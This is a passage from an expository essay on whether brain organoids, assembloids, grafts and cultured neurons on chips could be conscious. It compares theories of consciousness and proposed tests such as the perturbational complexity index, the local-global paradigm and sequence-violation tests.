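The neuroscientist Rafael Malach defends a different local view. In *Local neuronal relational structures underlying the contents of human conscious experience* (2021), he suggests that separate regions of the cortex each produce their own category of experience. He argues that experiments find activity across much of the cortex because ordinary experiences are complex, not because consciousness requires it. His view removes the objection that an organoid is too small to broadcast, but it makes specialisation more important, and an isolated organoid lacks specialisation. The graft in the Stanford rats comes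 closer to it, because many of the graft's neurons responded to whisker movements.

### Representing one's own states

Higher-order theories are much more demanding because they require a system to represent its own states. In the perspective article *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, Kosik (2024) describes the higher-order view as holding that large areas of the cortex cooperate to form these representations. Neither a lone organoid nor any existing assembloid has anything comparable. The feedback that neurons on a chip receive during a game is about events such as a missed ball, not about the neurons' own state. For an organoid transplanted into a rodent, the prediction depends on the host, and some philosophers doubt that rodents have higher-order thoughts at all.

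Kosik also checked organoids against GNWT, IIT and predictive processing. Predictive processing is a family of theories on which the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they are wrong. This requires predictions to travel down the cortex and meet sensory signals coming up. Kosik argues that the layers where this might happen are poorly defined in an organoid, and that organoids do not reproduce the expansion of the upper cortical layers in human evolution. He concludes that organoids currently satisfy none of the theories, with IIT as a "possible, albeit dubious" exception.

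He calls the statistical support for learning in the Pong study weak and doubts that anyone can say how the neurons interpreted the feedback. He argues that if patterns of stimulation only create a trained reflection of the input, crediting the neurons with experience is like saying that a camera has vision. This is a fair warning against inferring experience from a game score, but it doesn't show that the neurons failed to learn, and later controls by Zhou and colleagues strengthened the case that they did.

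Kosik includes the word "yet" in his title because he thinks the question of whether organoids are conscious will become more serious once they have more brain-like circuits, learn in closed loops and control robotic bodies. Organoids also produce orderly firing sequences without any input, which look to him like a framework ready to store experience. He asks whether a system with such a framework but no experience to store could be conscious, and leaves the question open.

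### Why IIT is the most permissive

Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) hold that consciousness depends only on integration. They set no minimum size and don't require senses, behaviour or even neurons.

Suppose an engineer wants a lamp to flash on every second step after a single starting pulse. One way is a loop of two on-off units, A and B. The pulse switches on A, and at every later step each unit copies what the other was doing one step earlier, so the activity passes back and forth. The lamp lights whenever B is on. Another way is a row of six units in which each copies the one before it. The pulse travels along the row, and the lamp lights whenever unit 2, 4 or 6 is on.

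| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop: unit that is on | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Row: unit that is on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Lamp in both versions | Off | On | Off | On | Off | On |

For six steps, nobody watching the lamps could tell the loop from the row. The engineer would have to add two units to the row for every extra flash.

Phi is complicated to calculate, but a simplified version captures the difference. It starts with how much information the system's present state gives about its next state, then measures how much of that information is lost when signals running in one direction between two parts of the system are blocked. The score is the smallest loss that any such cut causes.

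Two on-off units, A and B, that copy each other have four possible joint states. If A is on and B is off, the next state must be A off and B on. The present state therefore provides two bits of information, enough to narrow four equally likely possibilities to one. If a coin toss replaces the connection from B to A, B still copies A, but A could be on or off. Two possibilities remain, so the present state provides only one bit. Replacing the connection from A to B also loses one bit. Every cut therefore loses at least one bit, so the loop counts as integrated.

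In the feed-forward row, units 4, 5 and 6 send no signals back to units 1, 2 and 3, so blocking signals in that direction changes nothing and the row scores zero. A row of a million units would also score zero. The full calculation also covers past states and every combination of units, so the loop's phi is not simply one bit, but a purely feed-forward network still has a phi of zero. According to IIT, the loop would have a trace of experience and the row would have none. Critics have based a general objection to the theory on this result.

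Integrated information theory is permissive because feedback loops are so common. Owen and colleagues note that it allows minimal consciousness in something as simple as a photodiode, a light sensor. An organoid's neurons form an enormous number of loops, so its phi is almost certainly above zero. According to Croxford and Bayne, Christof Koch, one of the theory's best-known supporters, has suggested that certain organoids would probably have enough phi to indicate consciousness. On this theory, the experience would be very slight compared with a person's, and it would be painful only if the tissue's cause-effect structure resembled the one that corresponds to pain in a human brain.

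Under IIT, when several integrated groups of neurons overlap, only the group with the highest phi is conscious. Organoids have a core of a few strong connections among many weak ones, so the conscious group might be a small part of the tissue. Groups that don't overlap can each be conscious, so one organoid might have several tiny experiences instead of one.

Under IIT, two organoids joined by only a few fibres probably each have their own maximum of phi, and so their own experience. As the connections multiply, the phi of the whole assembloid should at some point exceed that of the parts, and the two experiences would become one. GNWT gives no reason to expect such a merger.

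The same rule applies to a transplant. Owen and colleagues suggest that the transplant might become part of the host's maximally integrated structure and so contribute to the host's experience. If it doesn't, it might have a separate experience or none. For neurons on a chip, closing the loop should make little direct difference. DishBrain's neurons exchanged signals with the computer through only eight controllable points but had a huge number of connections among themselves, so the maximally integrated structure would almost certainly lie within the tissue.

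IIT also gives brain tissue no special role. Owen and colleagues ask what the theory's supporters would say if a kidney organoid turned out to have a maximum of phi. Supporters could accept that the kidney tissue is conscious, or hope to prove that only neurons can achieve such a maximum. Some readers will see this as a reason to reject IIT, but it is useful to experimenters because such unusual predictions make the theory easier to distinguish from the others.

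### Brainstem and body

In 2007, the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that structures in the midbrain, part of the brainstem, are enough for basic consciousness. They combine information about the state of an animal's body, what it wants and what is around it. Neither a cortical organoid nor a chip of cortical neurons has a midbrain, so Merker's view gives no support to the idea that either is conscious.

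Midbrain organoids exist, however, and theorists disagree about what Merker's view implies for them. Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning suggested in 2021 that a functioning midbrain organoid would be a serious candidate for consciousness. Croxford and Bayne reply that Merker's claim concerns what the midbrain does, and that midbrain tissue in a dish has nothing to combine because it has no body to monitor and no surroundings to perceive. Their reading seems closer to the theory, which explains consciousness by this combining rather than by where it happens. The disagreement affects assembloids with brainstem tissue, such as the one from Kathuria's group.

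For Damasio and Seth, the body is essential. In Noema, Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Each cell in an organoid is alive and maintains itself, so if life at that level were enough, an organoid would qualify, but so would a patch of skin. If consciousness instead requires regulating a whole body, as Seth's account of feelings suggests, an organoid doesn't qualify. Connecting the cells to a game in a closed loop doesn't change this, since losing at Pong doesn't affect their survival. An organoid grafted into a living animal, however, can join circuits that regulate a body.

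Some philosophers go further and treat perception as an interaction between an organism and its surroundings. Croxford and Bayne quote Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, who compare a disembodied brain with a stomach outside a body. Such a stomach digests nothing, even if its internal states are the same as before. Croxford and Bayne don't rely on this view, because dreams and hallucinations don't seem to be interactions with anything.

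### The case against organoid consciousness

James Croxford and Tim Bayne, philosophers at Monash University, think it is a mistake to start from any one theory. They cite a review that found 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, with no sign that the field is converging. Instead, they look for conditions that most theories share and apply them to organoids with no senses, muscles or attached computer.

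Croxford and Bayne's embodiment constraint is that a brain has a real chance of supporting consciousness only if it has a history of having a body and interacting with the world. Every system we know to be conscious has such a history. Brains also need input to develop normally. People born with cataracts in both eyes never gain normal vision if surgeons remove the cataracts after age ten, while adults who develop cataracts see normally again once they are removed, even decades later. Croxford and Bayne compare consciousness with reading. A creature that had never seen a written word could conceivably read, but all actual readers have had a lot of practice with words.

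People still have experiences in dreams, when little information reaches them from outside. Croxford and Bayne answer that a dreaming brain has already had years of contact with the world. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that the history is necessary. Nobody has ever kept a full-sized human brain alive without a body from the start, so the evidence contains only embodied cases. The same confound makes it hard to separate architecture from substrate. The cataract evidence also concerns the quality of vision, since someone who sees shapes poorly can still see.

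The representationalist constraint is that only a system with representations can be conscious. Its proponents argue that GNWT, recurrent processing, higher-order theories and Merker's view all share this assumption, though they differ over which representations matter. A physical pattern represents something only if some part of a system uses it that way. Seaweed on a beach might happen to form the letters of "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone treats it as one. Similarly, a firing pattern in an organoid may look just like one that represents touch in a person, without representing anything.

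This argument seems stronger because it doesn't depend on how brains happen to develop, though people could still dispute what counts as using a pattern. Neurons in an organoid respond to each other's firing, which someone could call a very weak kind of use. Croxford and Bayne would presumably say that responding to a signal isn't the same as treating it as being about something, since otherwise every domino in a falling row would be using the one behind it.

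Neurons on a chip are a harder case, which Croxford and Bayne set aside along with organoids in animals. DishBrain's neurons responded to signals about the ball in ways that affected the game, which is much closer to using a signal as a sign of something. But software translated their spikes into paddle movements, so the program, rather than the neurons, may have interpreted the firing as movement.

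Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that IIT, quantum theories and dualism (the view that the mind is not physical) fit neither constraint. They argue that anyone who takes organoids seriously because of IIT should be equally concerned about thermostats, but they don't refute the theory.

Matthew Owen, who led the 2023 study, told Undark (2025) about a more radical objection. On this view, the human who has a brain is conscious, not the brain itself, so an organoid could never be conscious because it is only a part. This would rule out every organoid, however large and well connected, but it would leave open whether anything is felt when an isolated brain has the same activity as a dreaming person's. The view would also treat a graft as part of the animal.

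### The reply that dismissal is premature

Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, argue that sceptics are too confident. They grant that current organoids are small and disorganised, but point to progress with blood vessels, immune cells and distinct cortical layers. They also note that many scientists thought human brain development couldn't happen outside an embryo until organoids proved otherwise. Objections that organoids lack certain features should weaken as laboratories add them.

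One argument that brain organoids could become conscious is based on natural progression. Heart organoids start to beat on their own once they are mature enough, and brain organoids likewise develop neurons, connections and rhythms according to an internal programme. If so many brain functions appear this way, the argument goes, sceptics should explain why consciousness alone would not.

Heart cells beat without any input, but a retina needs light before it can detect anything, and a stomach needs food before it can digest. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like beating or like seeing. Organoids also don't simply keep developing when left alone. The five-year-old organoids at Harvard aged at the expected rate, but they lost neurons and didn't turn into miniature brains.

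Wood and colleagues also claim that the main theories, apart from the temporal theory, accommodate organoid consciousness and may even predict it. This is right for IIT but doubtful for GNWT. The paper takes synchronised activity as early evidence of a broadcast, but a broadcast has to carry particular information to systems that can use it, and synchrony alone doesn't show that. An epileptic seizure also synchronises large parts of the cortex, and people often lose consciousness during one.

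They limit their argument to assembloids and organoids with several regions, because tissue that models one region may lack the integration that IIT and GNWT require. This excludes a cortical organoid by itself, though on IIT it should qualify to some degree. Their argument is more persuasive against the claim that organoids will never be conscious than as a reason to think that any particular one is. Croxford and Bayne say explicitly that they haven't ruled organoid consciousness out, so the disagreement is mainly over who has the burden of proof.

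### Noise in cortical neurons

The philosopher Asger Kirkeby-Hinrup and the neuroscientist Elizabeth Stoll published the theoretical paper *Naturalizing perceptual experience* on 29 June 2026. The press reported it as evidence that language models can't be conscious but that engineers might produce consciousness outside a body. The paper starts from a difference between spinal and cortical neurons. In a spinal reflex, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove, a strong enough signal makes the next neuron fire, and small random fluctuations don't matter. A cortical neuron in an active state is so close to its firing threshold that a random leak of a few ions through its membrane can make it fire.

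Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll infer that experience depends on the cortex's sensitivity to noise, because activity in the cortex involves experience and the reflex does not. The inference is weak, because the cortex differs from a reflex circuit in many other ways, including size and feedback. They model the ions as quantum states and describe the resulting activity with mathematics similar to that of a hologram, but they acknowledge that other researchers have modelled the same noise productively with ordinary statistics. If ordinary statistics capture all the effects of the noise, the quantum description does not strengthen their case.

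The claims about AI and engineering come from an interview with Kirkeby-Hinrup and a co-author in *Understanding consciousness* (2026), a Bloomberg column reprinted in Mint. They say the theory excludes language models because these consist of deterministic information flowing through silicon chips. Language models often choose their next word partly at random, but software adds that randomness at the end, and it doesn't come from physical noise in the computing units. A silicon chip that amplified its own electrical noise would be harder to exclude. Kirkeby-Hinrup also told the columnist that engineers could one day "bioprint" suitable membranes from polymers like those in the ion channels of cortical neurons. These membranes would be manufactured but share some properties of living tissue, so the theory doesn't strictly require living cells.

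Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll say that to be conscious, an animal needs a cortex, or perhaps something that works like one, as birds may have. By their theory, a cortical organoid, an assembloid with cortical tissue, a graft and a chip of cortical neurons could all qualify, provided the cells enter the active state in which noise affects their firing. Researchers could measure this state directly, which is an advantage of the theory. An apallial mouse would not be conscious, no matter how well it moved.

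### Where the theories disagree

The theories disagree enough that tests on some of these preparations could distinguish between them. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* cites an analysis in which several theories imply that existing organoids could already be conscious, while many researchers do not expect organoids to be conscious in the near future.

The table covers the preparations as they are now. Most theorists expect a healthy host to be conscious with or without a graft, so the transplant column concerns whether the human tissue could take part in an experience. It could under almost all the theories, so an ordinary transplant is a poor way to tell them apart. The exception is a graft in an apallial mouse, where theories that tie experience to the cortex and Merker's theory make different predictions.

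Comparing two versions of one preparation can be more useful than testing it once, because the theories disagree about which changes should affect consciousness. If consciousness depends on action and feedback, it should matter whether the neurons' output affects the input they receive. Under integrated information theory (IIT), adding or removing that feedback around the same neurons should make hardly any difference, but connecting two organoids more and more densely should matter a great deal. Those added connections should matter much less under a theory that requires a body.

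| Theory | Lone cortical organoid | Assembloid | Transplanted organoid | Closed-loop chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNWT | No | Unlikely, unless a very small workspace is enough | Yes, if it joins the host's broadcast | No |
| Temporal circuit hypothesis | No | No | Yes, if it joins the host's networks | No |
| Recurrent processing | No on a strict reading, yes on a loose one | Possible with sensory input and two-way connections | Yes, if it exchanges signals with the host's cortex | No on a strict reading, yes on a loose one |
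| Malach's local view | Unlikely, because it has no specialised areas | Unclear | Yes, if it works as a specialised area | Unlikely |
| Higher-order theories | No | No | Only if the host represents its own states | No |
| IIT | Yes, to a small degree | Yes, as one experience or several | Yes, with the host or separately | Yes, with the loop open or closed |
| Merker's midbrain view | No | Disputed if it contains midbrain tissue | May change what the host experiences | No |
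| Views that require a living body | No | No | Yes, through the host's body | No for Seth and Damasio; Croxford and Bayne leave it open |
| Noise in cortical neurons | Possible | Possible, if it contains cortical tissue | Possible | Possible |
| Do the theories disagree? | Yes: mainly IIT and the noise theory against the rest | Yes: the widest range of answers | Little, except in a host without a cortex | Yes: especially about closing the loop |

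## Tests proposed for tissue that cannot report

Researchers can use a disagreement between theories only if they can measure something in the tissue that bears on it. Several of the tests suggested for organoids were first used with hospital patients who could not speak or move.

### One number for the echo of a pulse

Marcello Massimini, a neurophysiologist at the University of Milan, and his colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in 2013. It works like tapping an object and listening to the echo:

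1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire. The researchers repeat the pulse a few hundred times and average the results, so that unrelated activity cancels out.
2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response for about a third of a second. Software estimates which parts of the cortex responded, and when.
3. The software fills in a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where the response clearly exceeds the activity before the pulse, and 0 elsewhere.
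4. A compression algorithm, related to the one behind ZIP files, measures how far the table can shrink.

The algorithm reads the entries in order and cuts off a piece as soon as that piece is new. The last piece can be a leftover that repeats earlier material.

| Sixteen entries | How the algorithm cuts them | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0011001100110011 | 0 · 01 · 10 · 01100110011 | 4 |
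| 0110100010111001 | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 0101 · 1100 · 1 | 7 |

A response that stays in one spot produces a table of mostly zeros, which compresses well. A single slow wave that sweeps the whole cortex also produces a table that compresses well, because its rows are nearly the same. Only a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place is hard to compress.

The index then corrects for the size of the table and the share of ones in it:

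PCI = (*c* × log₂ *L*) / (*L* × *H*)

Here *c* is the number of pieces, *L* is the number of entries, and *H* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of entries that are 1. *H* equals 1 when half the entries are 1. A large random table scores about 1, and a large repetitive one scores close to 0.

The pulse matters because cells can easily produce irregular activity without affecting one another. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a 2026 review, treats synchrony, oscillations and entropy as measures of "proto-conscious states" in organoids, but a tissue of disconnected, randomly firing cells could have very high entropy. A pulse sent into such a tissue would not spread, so the tissue's PCI would be low.

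In people, the index follows experience better than it follows behaviour. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* reports long-lasting, widespread and varied brain responses during wakefulness, and also during dreams in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and under the anaesthetic ketamine, when a person may be unresponsive. In deep sleep and under other anaesthetics, the responses are brief, local and stereotyped.

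In 2016, Silvia Casarotto, Massimini and their colleagues tested the index on 150 people, some healthy and others with brain injuries, who could describe their experiences either at the time or on waking. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious cases from the unconscious ones without error, though this slightly overstates its accuracy because the team chose the threshold using the same people. The team then tested patients who could not communicate. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show small but definite signs of awareness such as following a mirror with their eyes, 36 scored above the threshold. So did nine of 43 patients who showed no signs of awareness.

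Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it. Scientific American notes that some unresponsive patients produce activity in the brain's motor areas when a researcher asks them to think about walking. But the index may have been wrong about some of the nine.

### From a head to a dish

In 2018, Lavazza and Massimini proposed using the perturbational complexity index (PCI) on organoids. It suits them because it doesn't require senses, muscles or cooperation. Its inventors designed it around the central claim of integrated information theory (IIT), that a conscious system is both unified and rich in distinct states. Nobody can calculate phi, IIT's measure of consciousness, for a whole brain, but someone who accepts IIT has reason to expect PCI to rise and fall with it.

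A version of the index can work on small pieces of brain tissue. D'Andola, Massimini and colleagues (2018) stimulated slices of ferret cortex with electrical pulses and recorded the responses with a grid of electrodes. Left alone, a slice falls into a slow rhythm in which its neurons fire together and then go silent, as they do in deep sleep. These silences cut short the response to each pulse, so its complexity was low. When the researchers added drugs that imitate the brain's chemical signals for wakefulness, the silences became weaker and complexity rose.

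Barbero-Castillo and colleagues (2021) used the same preparation to study inhibition. When they gradually blocked GABA, the slices became more synchronised and less complex. Cortical organoids start out with very few inhibitory neurons, so a low complexity score might reflect that shortage rather than how the tissue is connected.

The slices also illustrate how tissue could move towards a pass without being conscious, since hardly anyone thinks the drugs made a slice of ferret cortex conscious. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* (2026) makes a similar point about tissue that surgeons remove from patients. Scientists generally regard this tissue as unconscious, although it can be much larger than an organoid, with mature structure, and may even contain stored memories. Things that aren't alive can also produce a long, widespread and varied echo, as an oddly shaped pond would if a drop fell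 into it.

Applying the index to tissue a millimetre wide causes further problems. A magnetic pulse excites a patch of cortex a centimetre or more across, so an organoid would fit inside the area the pulse affects directly. There would be no distant regions for the activity to reach, and the contrast between a local response and a widespread one would lose its usual meaning. The coil also induces only weak currents in something so small. Researchers would have to use electrodes instead, and these can record their own pulses as spikes, as the DishBrain team found.

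Recording is also harder. *What the Tiny Cluster of Brain Cells in My Lab Are Telling Me*, Kosik's essay about his own laboratory, describes an array of more than 26,000 electrodes, covering about two square millimetres, that picks up a few hundred of an organoid's nearly one million neurons. An array also touches only the surface of the tissue, while an EEG records activity from much of the cortex at once.

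Researchers can't use the threshold of 0.31 for tissue in a dish, because the formula's correction for size works only for large tables. In a table of a million entries, the pattern 0011 repeated throughout gets an appropriately low score of about 0.00008. An organoid recorded with eight electrodes at ten moments gives a table of only 80 entries, where the same pattern scores (4 × 6.32) / 80, or 0.32, which is in the range of conscious people. Researchers could avoid this by comparing each table with shuffled versions of itself, but they would then need a new threshold, and they have no organoids known to be conscious or unconscious with which to set it.

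PCI could still be useful for comparisons within the same tissue, which is how the slice experiments used it. A team could track an organoid's score as the organoid matured or connected to another. The review *Brain Organoids* lists PCI among the approaches researchers have suggested for organoids, but reports no PCI score from one.

A conscious organoid could also fail the test. Many organoids burst spontaneously, and a pulse might set off another ordinary burst, which would compress well. If IIT is right that experience belongs only to the most integrated group of neurons, the electrodes might also not reach that group.

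### Four identical syllables and a different one

Tristan Bekinschtein, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and their colleagues published the local-global test in 2009. A listener hears groups of five sounds. In some groups, the last sound differs from the four before it, as in "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu". A brain can detect this local change by comparing each sound with the previous one.

After many repetitions of "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu", however, the listener expects the "bu". A group of "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba" then breaks the pattern, even though nothing changes within the group. To notice this global violation, a brain has to keep track of whole groups over several seconds. The researchers play the sounds in two kinds of block, so that a global violation contains a local change in only one of them.

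| Block | Usual group (80%) | Rare group (20%) | Does the rare group contain a local change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | ba-ba-ba-ba-ba | ba-ba-ba-ba-bu | Yes |
| Two | ba-ba-ba-ba-bu | ba-ba-ba-ba-ba | No |

Local changes produced an early response in the auditory cortex, whether or not the volunteers were paying attention. Global violations produced a later response across much of the brain, and only in volunteers who were attending to the sounds and aware of the violations. Of eight patients who could not communicate, only those who were conscious showed the global response. The test is connected to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Dehaene helped to develop. According to the theory, keeping information available for several seconds after a sound ends requires the workspace.

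Conscious people can fail this test, for example when they are absorbed in another task and don't notice the pattern. The researchers said from the start that a missing global response does not show a lack of consciousness.

It is less clear whether unconscious people can pass. Tzovara and colleagues (2015) played the sounds to 24 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. In ten of them, software could tell the brain's responses to usual groups of sounds from its responses to rare ones better than chance, although some of the ten were sedated, cooled and impossible to rouse. Naccache and colleagues replied that simpler statistical differences between the sounds might explain the result.

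That reply matters even more for a dish of neurons, because the simplest differences between the blocks are easy to calculate. "Bu" makes up 4% of the sounds in block one and 16% in block two, while "ba" falls from 96% to 84%. A cell that responds less to whatever it has received a lot of recently would respond more to "bu" in block one and slightly more to "ba" in block two, where each is scarcer. In both blocks, the last sound of the rare group would get a larger response than it does when that group is common, so the cell would show a global effect without storing any pattern.

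*Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) reports that organoid responses weaken with repeated stimulation. One control for this would be to present the same pulses in a shuffled order. Shuffling should change the response of tissue that has learned how the pulses are grouped, but not of tissue that only tracks how common each pulse is.

Even flat cultures may pass the local half of the test, which is the easier half. Yaron and colleagues (2025) stimulated separated rat cortical neurons at different electrodes and reported stronger responses to rare pulses than to common ones, with some sensitivity to how regular the sequence was. If scattered neurons on a plate can do this, a local response is very weak evidence of consciousness. The study did not use organoids, and the global half of the test remains a proposal for human tissue.

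Some researchers object to any test built this way. In a May 2026 *Neuron* paper, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux argue that common experiments confuse subjective experience with perception in general. AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?* (2026) explains that when someone consciously perceives a stimulus, the brain also produces stronger perceptual and cognitive signals, so a difference between conscious and unconscious trials could reflect either the experience or the stronger signals. According to Neuroscience News, the criticism extends to claims about organoids, fetuses, animals and AI.

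The local-global test is open to the same criticism. People who became aware of the pattern had also learned it, remembered it and could describe it, and the late brain response might accompany any of these. They occur together in people, so the response is a reasonable guide to experience, but in an organoid learning might occur without awareness.

### Eight tests with electrical pulses

Dehaene and Lucia Melloni extended this approach to organoids in an article published in *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum, had earlier helped lead a large experiment that tested GNWT against IIT. Weiler (2026) quotes her in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* as saying that she does not currently think organoids are conscious. She considers it conceivable that they could become conscious in future because the technology is developing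 so fast, and she wants the tests ready beforehand.

Their framework consists of eight tests of different difficulty, according to *Научат думать?*, a report from the Russian broadcaster Channel Five. All of them replace sounds with electrical pulses, because an organoid has no ears:

1. Electrodes deliver the same sequence of pulses to the tissue many times.
2. The experimenters then change the order of the pulses, or leave one out.
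3. They record the tissue's electrical activity and look for a response to the departure from the familiar sequence.

A pass means that the tissue responds to a broken expectation and not just to a pulse. Software can tell two sequences apart whenever their pulses differ, even if the tissue has no expectations, because different pulses excite different cells. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to compare the tissue's responses to the same sequence when it is familiar and when it is unexpected.

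Melloni and Dehaene attach particular importance to how the tissue responds when an expected pulse doesn't arrive. The electrodes deliver no stimulus at that moment, so any extra firing has to come from the tissue itself. Fatigue from repeated pulses can't easily explain this firing. If it occurs at the right moment, it suggests that the neurons have in some sense stored when the pulse was due.

In 2007, Greg Schwartz, Michael Berry and their colleagues flashed a light at regular intervals onto retinas removed from salamanders and mice. When the flashes stopped, some of the cells fired at about the time the next flash should have come. Few people believe that a retina in a dish is conscious, so a missing-pulse response on its own can come from an unconscious system, which is a good reason to have eight tests instead of one.

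A test's difficulty depends on the kind of regularity the tissue has to pick up. In 2015, Dehaene and four colleagues ranked the kinds of knowledge a brain can have about a sequence in five levels, from the simplest to the most abstract. Their ranking is separate from the list of eight tests, but it shows how such a scale can work. The examples below translate it into pulses at electrodes labelled A to F.

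| Level of knowledge | What the tissue would have to learn | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions and timing | B always follows A after a fifth of a second | B comes late |
| Chunks | A-B-C recurs as a unit in a longer stream | A-B-F |
| Order | In A-B-C and D-E-F, B and E come second | E comes first, as in E-A-F |
| Abstract patterns | Two the same and one different, as in A-A-B or C-C-D | E-F-E |
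| Nested structure | The second half mirrors the first, as in A-B-B-A or C-D-E-E-D-C | A-B-C-C-A-B |

Cells can learn the lowest level by strengthening the connections between neighbouring groups. The fourth level is harder because the tissue has to treat A-A-B and C-C-D as alike even though they share no electrodes. Tissue that had never received pulses at electrodes E and F could not have stored E-F-E as an exception, so a response to it would be impressive.

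According to Channel Five's account, some of the processes in the eight tests accompany consciousness in people. An organoid that showed the characteristic responses in several tests would give researchers grounds to study its cognitive abilities further. Melloni and Dehaene do not claim that organoids can think or feel. Melloni also warns that cells can pass on electrical signals without anything being felt, using Stanford's sensory-pathway assembloid as an example.

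This is a sensible limit on the claim. The framework's graded tests give more information than a single threshold would, and experimenters can run all of them on tissues with different architectures. GNWT's supporters should expect the harder tests to need specialised parts that can share information. If three linked organoids passed tests that single organoids failed, and the cells were otherwise alike, that would be evidence about what architecture contributes to this kind of processing.

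The tests are much less useful for deciding between GNWT and IIT. The row of units that flashed a lamp in the same rhythm as the loop had no phi, and engineers could in principle build a longer row to pass any of the eight tests. Under IIT, it would pass without having any experience. An ordinary computer program could also pass all of them. A mouse or a baby would probably fail a test of nested structure, although most scientists think mice are conscious. A conscious organoid could fail even the easier tests if the experimenters used the wrong pulses, just as most of Zhou and colleagues' settings failed with neurons on a chip.

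A pass also wouldn't answer Croxford and Bayne's point about representation. The framework can show that the tissue detects patterns among its inputs, but not that the inputs appear to the tissue as anything.

Researchers have not yet reported results from the full set of tests, but some of the methods are in place. The Tokyo group delivered daily pulses to connected organoids for two weeks. *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* also cites a study of organoids connected in loops whose title describes "sequence-specific entrainment", meaning that the networks' activity came to follow particular sequences of stimulation.

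### Anaesthetics

Another idea is to give the tissue a drug that removes consciousness in people and see whether the tissue's activity changes as brain activity does in people. The test relies on the observation that general anaesthetics abolish experience in anyone given enough, so it doesn't depend on one theory, although it fits particularly well with Aru's proposal about the large neurons of the cortex.

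Laboratories have already given organoids anaesthetics for reasons other than studying consciousness. *Anesthetic-induced neurodevelopmental changes with region-specific responses to propofol in forebrain organoids* investigates whether propofol, a common anaesthetic, could harm a developing brain. Cortical organoids given propofol fired more often and with larger spikes, and a marker of excitatory neurons fell at every stage the researchers examined. In organoids of the lower forebrain, a marker of inhibitory neurons fell only briefly, around day 25. The researchers interpret the extra firing as a sign that propofol makes the neurons mature faster.

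Propofol mostly quietens neurons in an adult brain, so an increase in activity in an organoid given the drug is a poor match for anaesthesia. The difference may be partly due to the age of the organoid's neurons. Propofol strengthens the effect of GABA, which can excite very young neurons because they contain more chloride than mature ones. The organoid also has few inhibitory neurons, so there is little GABA for the drug to work on. An organoid that had experiences might therefore show none of the usual signs of losing them.

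The anaesthetic test is also easy to pass, since anaesthetics act on many kinds of cell. In 2018, Yokawa and colleagues exposed Venus flytraps to ether, and the traps stopped closing when touched. Comparing several drugs would be more informative. In people, propofol lowers PCI, while ketamine, which often leaves the patient dreaming, keeps it high. If the two drugs also differed in this way in an organoid, a general slowing of the cells would be a less likely explanation. The result would still show only that the tissue responds to these drugs as a cortex does.

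### Sleep-like states

Some researchers look for states that resemble sleep and waking. They draw on PCI studies, in which pauses in neurons' firing during deep sleep break up the brain's response to stimulation. Tissue that could switch between sleep-like and wake-like states would at least have the two conditions that researchers compare in people.

Flat cultures of neurons can switch between sleep-like and wake-like activity. Hinard and colleagues (2012) found that mouse cortical neurons in a dish fired in bursts separated by pauses, much like a brain in deep sleep. When they added a mixture of the chemicals that keep a brain awake, the neurons fired steadily and irregularly instead, and the sleep-like pattern later returned. Human neural grafts in rats also alternate between bursts and silences, but nobody has shown that organoids have a wake-like state of their own.

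Sleep is a weak guide to consciousness. Jellyfish of the genus *Cassiopea* have a sleep-like state at night, although they have no brain. People woken from deep sleep sometimes describe a dream, so its slow rhythm doesn't guarantee that experience is absent.

### Learning that seems to need awareness

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, a neurobiologist and a philosopher of biology, suggest looking for what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this capacity can learn that a new combination means something its parts don't, for instance that a red light together with a high tone means food, while either one alone means nothing. It can then build on what it has learned to learn something else. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that a nervous system capable of this needs the features that most theories associate with consciousness, such as binding, memory and a sense of value. They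 treat the learning as a marker of minimal consciousness and do not claim that it causes consciousness.

A simpler version uses only a gap in time. In a 1998 experiment by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, volunteers repeatedly heard a tone and then felt a puff of air on the eye, which can teach people to blink at the tone. If the tone was still sounding when the puff came, people learned to blink whether or not they had noticed that the puff followed the tone. If there was a gap of half a second or a second between the two, only those who had noticed learned to blink. Researchers call learning across such a gap trace conditioning, because the brain has to hold on to a trace of the tone.

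An experimenter could test an organoid for trace conditioning by sending pulses to one electrode, waiting a second, and then sending a strong burst to another. The tissue would pass if the first pulses alone came to produce a response at the time the burst was due. Xenocortical mice, which carry grafts of human tissue, have already been given a version of this test, and the grafts did not help them link stimuli across a gap.

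Results for other kinds of learning are more encouraging. Robbins and colleagues (2026) connected mouse cortical organoids to a simulation in which they had to balance an upright pole on a cart. Most did better when an algorithm chose the training pulses based on past results than when it chose them at random. This shows that organoids can adapt towards a goal that someone else sets, but the task doesn't require them to handle new combinations or bridge a gap in time.

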